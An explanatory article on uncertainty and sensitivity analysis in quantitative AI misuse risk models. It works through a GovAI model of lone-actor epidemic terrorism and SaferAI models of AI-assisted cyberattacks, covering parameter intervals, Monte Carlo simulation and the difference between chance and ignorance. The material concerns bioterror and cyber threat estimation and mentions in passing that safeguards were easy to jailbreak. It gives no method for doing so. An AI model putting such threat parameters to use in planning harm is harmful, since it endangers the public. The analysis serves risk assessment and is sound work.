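# Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in models of AI misuse risk

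## What a misuse risk model multiplies together

A misuse risk model estimates how much harm people are likely to do with the help of an AI system. It multiplies together estimates of how many people could carry out a certain kind of attack, what fraction of them would try, how often they would succeed and how much damage a success would do. Each of these quantities is a parameter, and the sequence of them is the factor chain. Nobody knows most of the parameters well, so the result is a range, and the top of the range is often hundreds of times the bottom. Uncertainty analysis measures how wide the range is, and sensitivity analysis identifies which parameters cause that width. Risk analysts in nuclear power and finance have long used such methods, but their use on AI misuse is recent.

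AI companies already run capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do or help a person do, through benchmarks, red-team exercises in which testers play the attacker, or controlled trials. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that the companies' safety frameworks set thresholds on capability alone. Capability is only the source of the risk, and these thresholds leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and how an attack turns into damage. Righetti (2025) gives an example in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit research organisation GovAI. Suppose a study finds that an AI system enables 10% more science graduates to synthesise an influenza virus. How much this raises the chance of a major epidemic depends on how many such graduates there are and how many of them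 would ever want to cause one, and no test of the AI system can measure either.

### Medians, means and intervals

Suppose an analyst has to estimate how many frauds a criminal group attempts in a year. She writes a possible number on each of a hundred slips of paper, with each slip standing for one per cent of her confidence. She writes 1 on ten slips, 3 on twenty, 10 on forty, 30 on twenty and 100 on ten, then lays them out from lowest to highest.

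The middle slip reads 10, which is the median. The fifth slip from the bottom reads 1 (the 5th percentile) and the ninety-fifth reads 100 (the 95th percentile). The range from 1 to 100 is her 90% interval, meaning she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. The spread is the top of the interval divided by the bottom, here 100, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

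The mean is the sum of all the slips divided by a hundred, which is 20.7, about twice the median. Nearly half of the sum comes from the ten slips that read 100, although the analyst thinks a value that high is unlikely. Many quantities in misuse models have a similar long tail of large values, and their means also lie above their medians. The difference matters because these models usually output expected harm, which is the mean harm over all outcomes, weighted by probability and typically stated per year.

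### The GovAI model of lone-actor epidemics

Righetti models one narrow threat, which he calls lone wolf epidemic terrorism. In his model, a lone wolf is an individual or a group of at most five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic is an outbreak of a transmissible disease that causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model excludes states, larger groups and agents that do not spread from person to person, and Righetti suggests reading its output as a lower bound on the total biological risk from an AI system of a given capability.

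The factor chain has six parameters:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money to try;
- the laboratory success rate, the share of them who could synthesise a known virus under good conditions;
- the operational success rate, the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as detection by the police;
- the attempt rate, the share of capable people who in a given year would put at least a month of effort into causing an epidemic (Righetti's term is the radicalization rate);
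- the chance that a release escalates into an epidemic;
- the number of deaths if it does.

Each rate applies only to the people or events that remain after the previous step. The operational rate, for instance, describes people who have already shown they can do the laboratory work, and Righetti sets it higher than he would for the general population.

He runs the chain separately for three groups: people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else with the means to try. There are over a hundred times more STEM graduates than biology PhDs, but he estimates that a graduate is one twentieth as likely to succeed in the laboratory. His central estimates follow, with 90% intervals in brackets.

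| Parameter | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 [40,000–400,000] | 20 million [10–40 million] | 200 million [100–400 million] |
| Share who succeed in the laboratory | 20% [5–50%] | 1% [0.1–4%] | 0.05% [0.005–0.2%] |
| Operational success rate | 65% [40–100%] | 26% [10–70%] | 26% [10–70%] |
| Attempt rate, per million people per year | 0.3 [0.03–3] | 0.03 [0.003–0.3] | 0.01 [0.003–0.3] |
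| Chance of escalation | 20% [10–40%] | same | same |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million [0.1–10 million] | same | same |

Righetti grades the evidence behind the rows, which is uneven. He rates it as high for the number of people, which education statistics cover, and for deaths, for which the record of natural pandemics is a fair proxy. He has almost no direct evidence for the attempt rate, so he reasons from comparisons. About two loosely similar cases among STEM graduates in thirty years suggest a rate near 0.01 per million people a year, while the frequency of attempts to assassinate US presidents suggests a rate nearer 0.1. His figure for STEM graduates lies between the two. He estimates the chance of escalation by multiplying three judgements (40%, 50% and 80%), and rounds the product, 16%, up to 20%.

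With every input at its central value, 20% of the 150,000 biology PhDs, or 30,000 people, could do the laboratory work, and 65% of those, or 19,500, would get past the other obstacles. At 0.3 attempts per million people a year, that group makes about 0.006 capable attempts a year, or one every 170 years. The same steps give 52,000 capable STEM graduates, who make 0.0016 attempts a year, and 26,000 capable people in the last group, who make 0.0003. Altogether, about 97,500 capable people make 0.0077 attempts a year. One attempt in five escalates, so the annual chance of an epidemic is about 0.15%. Biology PhDs are a fifth of the capable people but make three quarters of the attempts.

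Righetti's published chance is also 0.15% a year. He gets it from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every parameter from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this 100,000 times. The interval, 0.02% to 1.4%, runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results.

The summary tables appear to mislabel the operational row, which makes the count of capable people hard to reproduce. They describe the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but that reading leaves about 232,000 capable people, more than two and a half times the 89,000 that Righetti publishes. Treating the figures as the share who succeed gives the 97,500 above, which is close to the published count, and a more detailed table in the same report does label the row as a success rate. The value for people without a PhD also varies, from 26% in the results tables to 33% in the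 executive summary and 50% in the text. With 50%, the hand calculation gives about 170,000 capable people but an epidemic chance of only 0.19%, so the inconsistency has little effect on the headline result.

A 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths comes to about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but Righetti's published baseline is 2,000, with an interval of 146 to 35,000. The two figures probably differ because the first is calculated from a mean and the second is a median. He describes the 2.5 million as a mean over a range, and with an interval of 0.1 to 10 million, the median would be lower. The 2,000 is the median across simulated draws, each of which yields an expected number of deaths, averaged over whether an attack happens and succeeds that year. The mean across the draws would be higher.

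### What the GovAI model attributes to AI

Uplift is the change that access to an AI system causes in a parameter or in total risk. To estimate it, Righetti changes some of the inputs and runs the model again. His scenario A, "AI Lab & Ops Coach", supposes that future AI systems have passed two tests. In a randomised trial, AI assistance raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a virology protocol within three months from 1% to 11%. In a second trial, graduates with AI assistance write attack plans that a panel of judges scores as satisfactory, at 7 out of 9. Scenario B adds help with identifying a more dangerous virus, which raises the chance of escalation to 30% and the deaths in an epidemic to 10 million. Neither scenario includes any new safeguards.

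| Result | Baseline | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 [23,000–405,000] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] | 981,000 [206,000–4.87 million] |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% [0.02–1.4%] | 1.05% [0.15–12.75%] | 1.3% [0.17–14.63%] |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 [146–35,000] | 14,000 [1,200–305,000] | 52,000 [4,000–985,000] |

The uplift in scenario A is therefore 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti converts this into roughly $100 billion, using a value of about $8.75 million per life from FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Eleven reviewers who made their own estimates arrived at broadly similar medians.

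The number of capable people rises elevenfold in scenario A while the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people come from groups with low attempt rates. The sevenfold rise also depends on three guesses beyond the two tests. Righetti doubles the laboratory success rate of biology PhDs, arguing that a system good enough to teach graduates would also help experts somewhat. He raises the rate for the last group to 1%. He also doubles the attempt rate of everyone without a PhD, since more people might try once they know that an AI system improves their odds. These guesses are reasonable, but a trial of laboratory skill would not test the attempt rate.

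If the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates goes from 1% to 11% and every other central input stays at its baseline, the hand calculation gives an epidemic chance of about 0.47% a year, a threefold rise. The success rate, which the laboratory trial measures, thus accounts for about a third of the increase in scenario A, and the assumptions that Righetti adds account for the rest.

The planning test does not change any number in the table of inputs. Righetti reasons that AI assistance with planning would raise the operational success rate, but that the newly capable graduates would be less exceptional than the few who can succeed today, which would lower it. He assumes that the two effects cancel out and leaves the rate at 26%.

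### The SaferAI cyber models

The chain begins differently for cyberattacks because there is a record of past events to start from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from SaferAI, presents nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from amateurs who send phishing emails to state agencies engaged in espionage. Every model multiplies the same four factors to get the expected annual loss: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success in US dollars.

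The GovAI chain starts from everyone who might attack and narrows that group with an attempt rate, while the SaferAI chain starts from active attackers, each of whom can make many attempts a year.

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of probabilities, one for each step of the attack. Murray and colleagues take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 objectives, or tactics, and include a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Experts estimate the probability of success at each step, given success at the previous one, and the model multiplies these estimates. Where either of two techniques would be enough to complete a step, the model combines their probabilities. For example, if the techniques work 30% and 20% of the time, independently of each other, there is a 44% chance that at least one works. Some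 preparatory steps get a probability of 100% because an attempt does not begin until the attacker has completed them. The probabilities of the later steps then reflect how well the attacker prepared.

Suppose 200 groups each make 50 attempts a year, an attempt has five steps with a 50% chance of success at each, and a success costs the victim $100,000. The probability of completing all five steps is about 3.1%, so the 10,000 attempts produce roughly 310 successes and $31 million in losses. If AI assistance raises the chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, the probability of completing all five rises to 7.8%. Losses rise to about 2.5 times the original figure, although each step's chance of success rose by only a fifth. Murray and colleagues call the ratio of the two overall success probabilities efficacy uplift, and the corresponding ratio for the number of attempts (attackers multiplied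 by attempts per attacker) volume uplift. If the groups also made 50% more attempts, the two ratios would multiply, and losses would be about 3.7 times the original figure.

Murray and colleagues compare three cases. The baseline assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI, and it draws mostly on incident data from before criminals widely adopted AI. In the second case, attackers have the best AI systems of October 2025. In the third, they have a system that can reliably solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine human experts estimated how a benchmark result affects each factor for one scenario, ransomware against small firms, and a language model simulating experts did the same for the other eight.

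In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss with the AI systems of 2025 exceeds the baseline, and it is higher still for a system that solves both benchmarks. None of the four factors accounts for most of the increase across the scenarios. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, the estimated loss fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model, which predicted that current AI tools would hinder the attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, removing the tail that had raised the mean. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

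The GovAI and SaferAI results are hard to compare because Righetti's headline figures are median deaths, while SaferAI reports uplift as the mean loss with AI divided by the mean loss without it. Like scenario A, though, the SaferAI models leave out new defences. They also assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system. Murray and colleagues point out that the models could also multiply by the probability that an attacker gets past the system's safeguards. They omitted this factor because even the leading systems of 2025 were still easy enough to jailbreak, meaning that users could get around their restrictions with prompts. They expect the factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

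## Separating chance from ignorance

Righetti's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, with an interval of 146 to 35,000, is an average over many possible years, not a forecast for any one year. An epidemic in his model kills more than 10,000 people, so no year can have 2,000 deaths. Almost every year has none, and the rare year with an epidemic probably has at least 100,000, the low end of his range for a single epidemic. The whole interval lies between these two outcomes, and its width comes mostly from uncertainty about the average.

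Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and would remain even if the analyst knew every parameter exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more evidence could reduce it. Someone who picks up a bent coin has both kinds. She does not know how often it lands heads, and although she could estimate that closely by flipping it a thousand times, she still could not predict the next flip.

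There is a lot of ignorance about the risks of advanced AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the short historical record, outside researchers' lack of access to the systems' internals, and developers' practice of fitting systems to data instead of designing each part. They expect this ignorance to last as long as developers build AI this way.

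### A frequency that is itself uncertain

The standard way to separate chance from ignorance comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) defines a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a triplet with its probability and consequences, and the risk is the full set of these triplets. Sorting the scenarios by severity and adding up their probabilities, starting from the worst, gives a risk curve, which shows the probability of exceeding each level of damage.

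Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because it treats a rare disaster and a frequent minor harm as equal whenever their products match. For example, 3,750 deaths every year and a 0.15% annual chance of 2.5 million deaths have the same expected harm but very different risk curves.

They add that a full description of a risk requires a family of curves, not just one, because the word "probability" has two meanings, which they name separately. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, such as the share of coin flips that land heads, and is a fact about the world even if the trials are only a thought experiment. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief. To set its scale, they imagine a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A person who gives her horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident that it will win as she would be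 of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

Having separate names for chance and ignorance lets an analyst state a probability about a frequency. She might be 90% sure that the bent coin lands heads between 40% and 70% of the time. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, calls this format "probability of frequency" and considers it the most general and useful way to express how likely something is. It suits situations that repeat, or that an analyst can imagine repeating, when nobody has run the trials. His table of terms lists "aleatory" under frequency and "epistemic" under degree of belief.

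### Reading the GovAI baseline

If someone could run the world under present conditions for many thousands of years, they could count the lone-actor epidemics and get their frequency. Nobody can do this, so Righetti has only beliefs about the frequency, centred on 0.15% a year with an interval of 0.02% to 1.4%. The table shows what the low, central and high values would imply if each were the true frequency, with an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

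| If the true frequency is | One epidemic about every | Chance of at least one in ten years | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% a year | 5,000 years | 0.2% | 500 |
| 0.15% a year | 667 years | 1.5% | 3,750 |
| 1.4% a year | 71 years | 13% | 35,000 |

Within each row, chance determines whether an epidemic occurs in a given year. In the middle row, one occurs on average once every 667 years, and research could not reveal in which year. Ignorance means not knowing which row is correct. Intelligence on how often people attempt such attacks would reduce that ignorance, while safeguards that stop attempts would lower the true frequency of epidemics.

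Ten years without any deaths had a 98.5% chance of happening in the middle row and an 87% chance in the bottom one, so they would be hardly any evidence against either. A reader who takes 146 to 35,000 as the range of annual deaths will expect at least 146 deaths in nineteen years out of twenty, and may conclude after those ten years that the model was alarmist. Even fifty years without deaths would only halve the odds of the bottom row relative to the top one. Righetti cites a similar point from JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government: checking predictions of rare events against the past reveals little about their accuracy.

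A health ministry could make the opposite mistake and treat 35,000 deaths as the worst plausible year. It would then prepare for about a third of the deaths in the smallest epidemic in Righetti's range.

### Parameters that contain both

Righetti's interval reflects chance as well as ignorance, because some of his parameters contain both. Each draw in his simulation picks one death toll between 100,000 and 10 million. Much of that range is chance, since some epidemics kill far more people than others. The analyst is ignorant of the average death toll. The sources that Righetti compares mostly imply averages between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, or 0.4 million to 1.1 million after excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million. Individual epidemics in his range differ by a factor of up to 100, while the estimates of the average differ by a factor of about 11.

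If all the variation in deaths were chance and the average were known to be 2.5 million, the interval for expected deaths would run from 500 to 35,000, as in the table. That is a 70-fold spread, compared with the published 240-fold. The average is also uncertain, so ignorance alone would probably produce a spread between 70-fold and 240-fold.

The chance of escalation has the reverse problem. Righetti's 20% estimate combines three judgements: a 40% chance that known virus designs could cause an epidemic at all, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable one, and an 80% chance that the release then takes off. The second and third can turn out differently for each attacker, but the first is a fact about biology that is the same for all of them. In Righetti's survey, both experts' and forecasters' answers about it clustered at two extremes, and he gave the survey little weight.

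If the first judgement is a single yes-or-no fact, the chance of escalation is 40% when a suitable design exists and zero when none does. Averaging the two cases gives 16%, which is the right number for expected harm in a single year but the wrong one for learning from experience. If ten releases had failed to spread, an analyst who treated the 16% as pure chance would still give the eleventh a 16% chance. An analyst who separated chance from ignorance would calculate that ten failures in a row had only a 0.6% chance of happening if a suitable design existed, and would now be more than 99% sure that none did.

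### Simulating with two loops

A two-level Monte Carlo simulation keeps chance and ignorance apart by putting one loop inside another:

1. Draw one value for each parameter from its distribution, and treat this set of values as the truth.
2. Keep the values fixed and simulate many years. For each year, draw at random how many capable attempts take place, whether any of them escalates, and how many people die.
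3. Record the results for this set of values, such as the average deaths per year, the share of years with an epidemic, and the share of years with more than a million deaths.
4. Go back to step 1, draw a new set of values, and repeat thousands of times.

The inner loop (step 2) produces one risk curve, which shows how outcomes would vary by chance from year to year if the parameters had a given set of values. The outer loop repeats this for different values and produces Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves. An analyst can use the family to get an interval for any feature of the curve, including the chance of a very bad year. For example, if half of all epidemics killed more than a million people, Righetti's figures would imply a 0.075% annual chance of an epidemic that deadly, with an interval of 0.01% to 0.7%.

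The inner loop has to be long when the event is rare. If an epidemic has a 0.15% chance of occurring each year, a run of 1,000 simulated years contains 1.5 epidemics on average, and 22% of such runs contain none. This randomness would carry over into the outer loop and look like extra ignorance. Running 100,000 inner years for each of 10,000 outer draws requires simulating a billion years, although analysts can often replace the inner loop with a formula.

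Once the parameters are fixed, expected harm (the average over chance) is the frequency of attacks times their average damage, so a single loop over the parameters is enough.

### What SaferAI's single loop leaves out

Murray and colleagues use a single loop for the cyber models, so the variation between draws reflects only the experts' ignorance. They list the two-level method as a possible extension, which they omitted "to preserve parsimony and interpretability in this first pass". This is a reasonable choice for models meant to estimate expected loss, but it limits the claims the output can support.

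The methodology paper gives two examples of such claims. The first is that, if an AI system passes a certain benchmark score, analysts can be 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion. A single loop can support this claim because it is about an average. The second is an "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages". Read literally, this claim is about the damage in an actual year, so it requires the second loop.

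How much the difference matters depends on how the losses arise. In the earlier illustration, 310 successful attacks a year cost $100,000 each, for a total of $31 million. If the attacks are independent, their number varies by chance between about 280 and 340 in most years, and losses between $28 million and $34 million, so the second loop would add almost nothing.

Suppose instead that one successful attack in a thousand costs $50 million and the others cost about $50,000 each. The average cost is still $100,000, and the expected loss is still $31 million. But in 73% of years no $50 million attack occurs, and losses come to about $15.5 million. In the other 27% they are at least $65 million. A single loop gives the same answer for both cases, but an insurer would need to know which one applies to decide how much money to hold in reserve.

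Fat tails, where rare and extreme cases account for much of the total, can also distort estimates of the mean. Murray and colleagues ask their estimators for a mean and an interval around it, and they instruct the simulated experts that the interval should not reflect variation within the population of attacks. An expert who has seen only the $50,000 cases might put the mean near $50,000, and the model would then miss half of the expected loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when the distribution has a fat tail, and they recommend modelling such risks separately.

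### Whether an attacker's decision has a probability

Whether a release spreads is partly luck, but whether anyone attempts an attack depends on a person's decision. Analysts of terrorism have long disagreed about whether such a decision can have a probability. Righetti acknowledges the dispute and cites, among other works, Brown and Cox's 2011 paper "How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts."

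One option is to treat attackers' decisions as chance. Each decision is deliberate, but the number of attempts across 20 million STEM graduates can have a fairly stable long-run rate, just as a large country has a fairly stable murder rate. Righetti uses this kind of rate for attempts. The approach is weakest for small populations, such as a handful of state agencies choosing whether to launch an espionage campaign. Such a group has no stable rate, and even among graduates comparable cases are very rare.

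Others treat the attacker's decision as something the analyst does not know. The attacker may already have decided, in which case the uncertainty comes only from the defender's ignorance. Kaplan and Garrick's definition still allows the analyst to assign a probability, since it treats probability as a description of a state of knowledge, which can apply to an event that happens once. They argue that when data are insufficient, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Righetti quotes Aven and Renn (2009), who describe expert judgement about terrorism as "the main source for reducing epistemic uncertainty". They also recommend that such analyses be only semi-quantitative, combining numbers with qualitative considerations, because attacks are rare.

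The main objection is that an attacker, unlike a virus or a failing pump, can respond to what the defender does. Suppose a defender believes there is an 80% chance that an attacker will strike target A, where the loss would be 100, and a 20% chance that he will strike target B, where the loss would be 60. The expected loss is 92. Guarding A would cut the loss there to 10 and, if the probabilities stayed the same, the expected loss to 20. But an attacker who sees the guards strikes B instead, and the loss is 60. Even if the defender's probabilities were accurate when she estimated them, guarding A changed them.

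Those who favour probabilities can reply that she should have estimated the chance of an attack on each target given that A was guarded, and made a separate estimate for every defence under consideration. Critics answer that she would then need to know what the attacker wants and knows, and he may know more than she does. An example from Kaplan and Garrick supports the critics. Someone in Los Angeles put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said there was no risk in reaching inside, and he was right given what he knew, but the person who put the snake there knew otherwise. An expert panel can likewise reason well from everything it knows and miss a risk that the attacker knows about.

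Critics can also point to how widely the estimates vary. Righetti notes that Bunn (2006) and Mueller (2009) reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism with similar models. These critics would instead leave out the probability of an attack, estimate the damage if one happens, and choose defences that hold up against whatever the attacker does. But this gives no way to compare threats that are attempted at different rates. In Righetti's model, an attempt by someone with the necessary skills causes 500,000 deaths on average (a 20% chance of 2.5 million), whether such attempts happen every ten years or every ten thousand. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention needs some view on which is closer, and its budget will imply a probability even if the government doesn't state one.

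The objection is strongest when the model is used to compare defences. To state today's risk, a degree of belief about the attempt rate is enough, provided its interval is wide enough to reflect how little anyone knows. To decide on safeguards, the analyst also has to consider how attackers would respond to each one. The published models do this only in part. The doubled attempt rates in Righetti's scenario A allow for attackers who respond to better prospects. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers, but their models do not link the two.

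In a two-level simulation, the outer loop samples the attempt rate and the inner loop samples the number of attempts in a given year. A strategic response by attackers changes the distribution of the attempt rate, so neither loop can represent it. The analyst has to set a new distribution for each safeguard she compares, or model how attackers adapt.

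## Carrying the ranges through to the total

Each parameter in Righetti's model has a 90% interval, and these must be combined into one interval for expected deaths. The simplest method multiplies all the low ends together to get the lower bound, and all the high ends to get the upper bound. The result is far too wide, because it assumes that every parameter is at its low end, or its high end, at once. If the parameters are independent, a high value of one often comes with a low value of another, and the two partly cancel.

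### The square-root rule

The cancelling is easiest to measure on a log scale, where every factor of ten takes up the same distance. A parameter's log-width is the base-10 logarithm of its spread. The attempt rate for biology PhDs runs from 0.03 to 3 per million people a year, a spread of 100, so its log-width is 2. Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms.

The rule for combining log-widths is exact for lognormal distributions. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. It is always positive, has a long tail of large values, and is as likely to exceed ten times its median as to fall below a tenth of it. Righetti often assumes lognormals because many of his parameters have large uncertainty and long tails. *Charged-Particle Thermonuclear Reaction Rates* (2010) gives a more general reason to expect them, which is that a sum of many small contributions tends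 towards a bell curve, so a product of many factors tends towards a lognormal. Lognormals also simplify the calculation because their product is itself lognormal. *Propagation of Uncertainty in Risk Analysis and Safety Integrity Level Composition* (2015) treats this kind of property as desirable in distributions for risk factors.

The rule takes four steps to derive:

1. The 90% interval of a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side of the centre, so it is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If the logarithm of a parameter has standard deviation s, the parameter's log-width is w = 3.29s.
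2. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.
3. Variances (squared standard deviations) add when the quantities are independent. Suppose one logarithm is a above its average and another is b above its average. Their sum is a + b above its own average, and the square of that is a² + b² + 2ab. For independent quantities the term 2ab averages out to zero, which leaves the two variances.
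4. A sum of independent bell curves is another bell curve, so step 1 applies to the total as well. Its log-width W therefore satisfies W² = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² and so on, with one term for each parameter.

The log-width of the total is the square root of the sum of the squares of the parameters' log-widths. *On the Variability Estimation of Lognormal Distribution* (2015) states the same property for two lognormals, in terms of variances. A parameter three orders of magnitude wide and another four orders wide give a total five orders wide, not seven. Ten parameters that are each one order wide give a total 3.2 orders wide, not ten.

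### The biology PhDs, factor by factor

The rule can be checked against Righetti's figures for biology PhDs. The number of people and the laboratory success rate each have a spread of 10, and the operational success rate has a spread of 2.5. Their log-widths are 1, 1 and 0.4, which the rule combines into 1.47. This implies between 2,300 and 69,000 capable PhDs, close to the published interval of 2,000 to 66,000, which comes from a simulation.

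The next factor is the attempt rate. The middle of a range on a log scale is the square root of the product of its two ends, which is about 11,500 for the number of capable people and 0.3 per million for the attempt rate. Multiplying these gives 0.34% a year. The log-widths of the two ranges, 1.52 and 2, combine into 2.51, so the top of the resulting interval is about 320 times the bottom. The interval therefore runs from 0.02% to 6% a year, which matches the published interval, and the published central figure is 0.35%.

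Multiplying the extremes would have given a range of 0.006% to 20%. The capable population and the attempt rate both fall in their lowest twentieth only once in 400 draws. That range is a 98% interval, and labelling it a 90% interval would overstate the analyst's uncertainty.

The chance of escalation and the number of deaths complete the chain. The table shows how the spread grows with each factor.

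| Factor | 90% interval | Log-width | Spread so far, by the rule | Spread so far, multiplying extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable PhDs | 2,000–66,000 | 1.52 | 33 | 33 |
| Attempt rate, per million per year | 0.03–3 | 2.00 | 320 | 3,300 |
| Chance of escalation | 10–40% | 0.60 | 380 | 13,200 |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 0.1–10 million | 2.00 | 1,850 | 1.3 million |

The chance of escalation barely widens the total range, because its log-width is small and squaring makes it smaller still. Expected deaths from biology PhDs have a median of about 690 a year, with an interval of 16 to 30,000. Combining the extremes of the ranges would have given an interval from less than one death a year to 790,000.

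The rule also explains how a model with many uncertain parameters can support a confident claim about the total. Murray and colleagues compare their method with safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe. High confidence in a safety case's conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every step. In a model with four independent parameters, there is only a 66% chance that all of them lie inside their 90% intervals. But the interval for the total still has a 90% chance of containing the true value, because it allows for cases where one parameter is outside its range and the others offset it. Murray and colleagues accept that their method partly shares the difficulty with safety cases, but they think intervals and simulation make confident overall claims possible.

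Errors cancel only if they are independent. If an estimator sets each of five factors 20% too low, the product is 67% too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about one source of this bias, the "multiple-stage fallacy". People who estimate a long chain of probabilities may forget that anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, or may hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. Either habit lowers the total, and an interval built with the square-root rule will not show the bias.

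### Why the published total is narrower

The high end of the chain for biology PhDs is 1,850 times the low end, while Righetti's total for all three groups runs from 146 to 35,000, a ratio of 240. Adding STEM graduates and everyone else reduces the relative uncertainty in the total, even though it adds uncertain parameters.

The published interval is 0.02% to 6% a year for biology PhDs alone and 0.1% to 8% for all three groups. Including the other groups therefore narrows the interval in relative terms, because the low end rises fivefold and the high end by only a third. The low end rises more because the total is small only if all three rates are small, while one high rate is enough to make it large. Under the published ranges, the chance of less than one attempt per thousand years (0.1% a year) is 24% for biology PhDs, about 49% for STEM graduates and 63% for the others. All three groups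 fall below that level together only about 7% of the time, so 0.1% is close to the 5th percentile for the total. This assumes that the three attempt rates vary independently. A common cause that raised or lowered them together would remove most of the narrowing.

Addition explains only part of the difference. The published chance of an epidemic from any group, 0.02% to 1.4%, has a spread of 70. Multiplying it by a death toll with a spread of 100 should give a total spread of about 530, more than twice the published one. The simulation may reject death tolls outside 100,000 to 10 million, which would reduce the total spread to about 270. Drawing a separate death toll for each group would have a similar effect, because high and low tolls would partly average out.

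The eleven reviewers' estimates also widen along the chain. Righetti reports that their median interval covers about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the chance of an epidemic and three for expected deaths. The reviewers could depart from the model in their final figures, so the widening is not just an effect of the arithmetic.

### Running the simulation

The square-root rule covers products of lognormals, but real models also add groups together and contain parameters that cannot be lognormal. A lognormal that matched the operational success rate of biology PhDs, 40% to 100%, would put one draw in twenty above 100%. For probabilities, Righetti therefore uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. A Monte Carlo simulation can handle any of these:

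1. Choose a distribution for each parameter.
2. Draw one value from each distribution. For a lognormal, draw a number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiply the median by the spread raised to the power z/3.29.
3. Multiply the values along each group's chain and add up the groups.
4. Record the total, return to step 2, and repeat thousands of times.
5. Sort the recorded totals. The one in the middle is the median, the ones 5% and 95% of the way up are the ends of the 90% interval, and the average of them all is the mean.

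The attempt rate for biology PhDs has a median of 0.3 per million a year and a spread of 100, so a draw with z = 1 gives a rate of 1.2 per million a year. If the same draw gives 8,000 capable PhDs, a 15% chance of escalation and 3 million deaths, the expected deaths from this group are 0.0096 attempts a year, times 15%, times 3 million, or about 4,300 a year, while another draw might give 50.

When several experts have estimated the same parameters, Murray and colleagues combine draws from all the experts' distributions, so disagreement between experts also widens the range of the total.

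### The median and the mean of the total

Righetti describes his 2,000 expected deaths a year as a median when he explains a chart of simulated deaths. This is consistent with the interval of 146 to 35,000, whose midpoint on a log scale is about 2,260. The mean of a distribution this skewed would be much closer to the top of the interval.

If the total is lognormal with that interval, its mean is about 9,000 deaths a year, four times the median. About 80% of the draws lie below the mean. The top 5% of draws, those above 35,000, account for half of the mean, and the top 1% account for a quarter.

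The gap between mean and median grows quickly with the spread. The table applies to any lognormal quantity. Its last column gives the sampling error, the typical distance between a simulation's mean and the mean it would reach with unlimited samples.

| Spread | Mean divided by median | Share of the mean from the top 5% of draws | Sampling error of the mean at 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 17% | 0.8% |
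| 100 | 2.7 | 40% | 2.5% |
| 240 | 4.0 | 51% | 3.9% |
| 1,850 | 13.7 | 74% | 14% |

The distinction hardly matters for narrow ranges. *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables* treats lognormals as nearly identical to normal distributions when the standard deviation of their natural logarithm is 0.25 or less, which corresponds to a spread of about 2.3. Among the parameters for biology PhDs, only the operational success rate is close to that narrow.

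The mean can also be calculated from the inputs, because the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. A lognormal attempt rate with an interval of 0.03 to 3 per million has a median of 0.3 and a mean of 0.8. Using the mean of every parameter in all three groups gives a total mean of about 15,000 expected deaths a year. Much of this total comes from death tolls above 10 million, which the lognormal allows but Righetti's interval excludes. If no epidemic can kill more than 10 million people, the mean falls to about 9,600, close to the 9,000 from the published interval.

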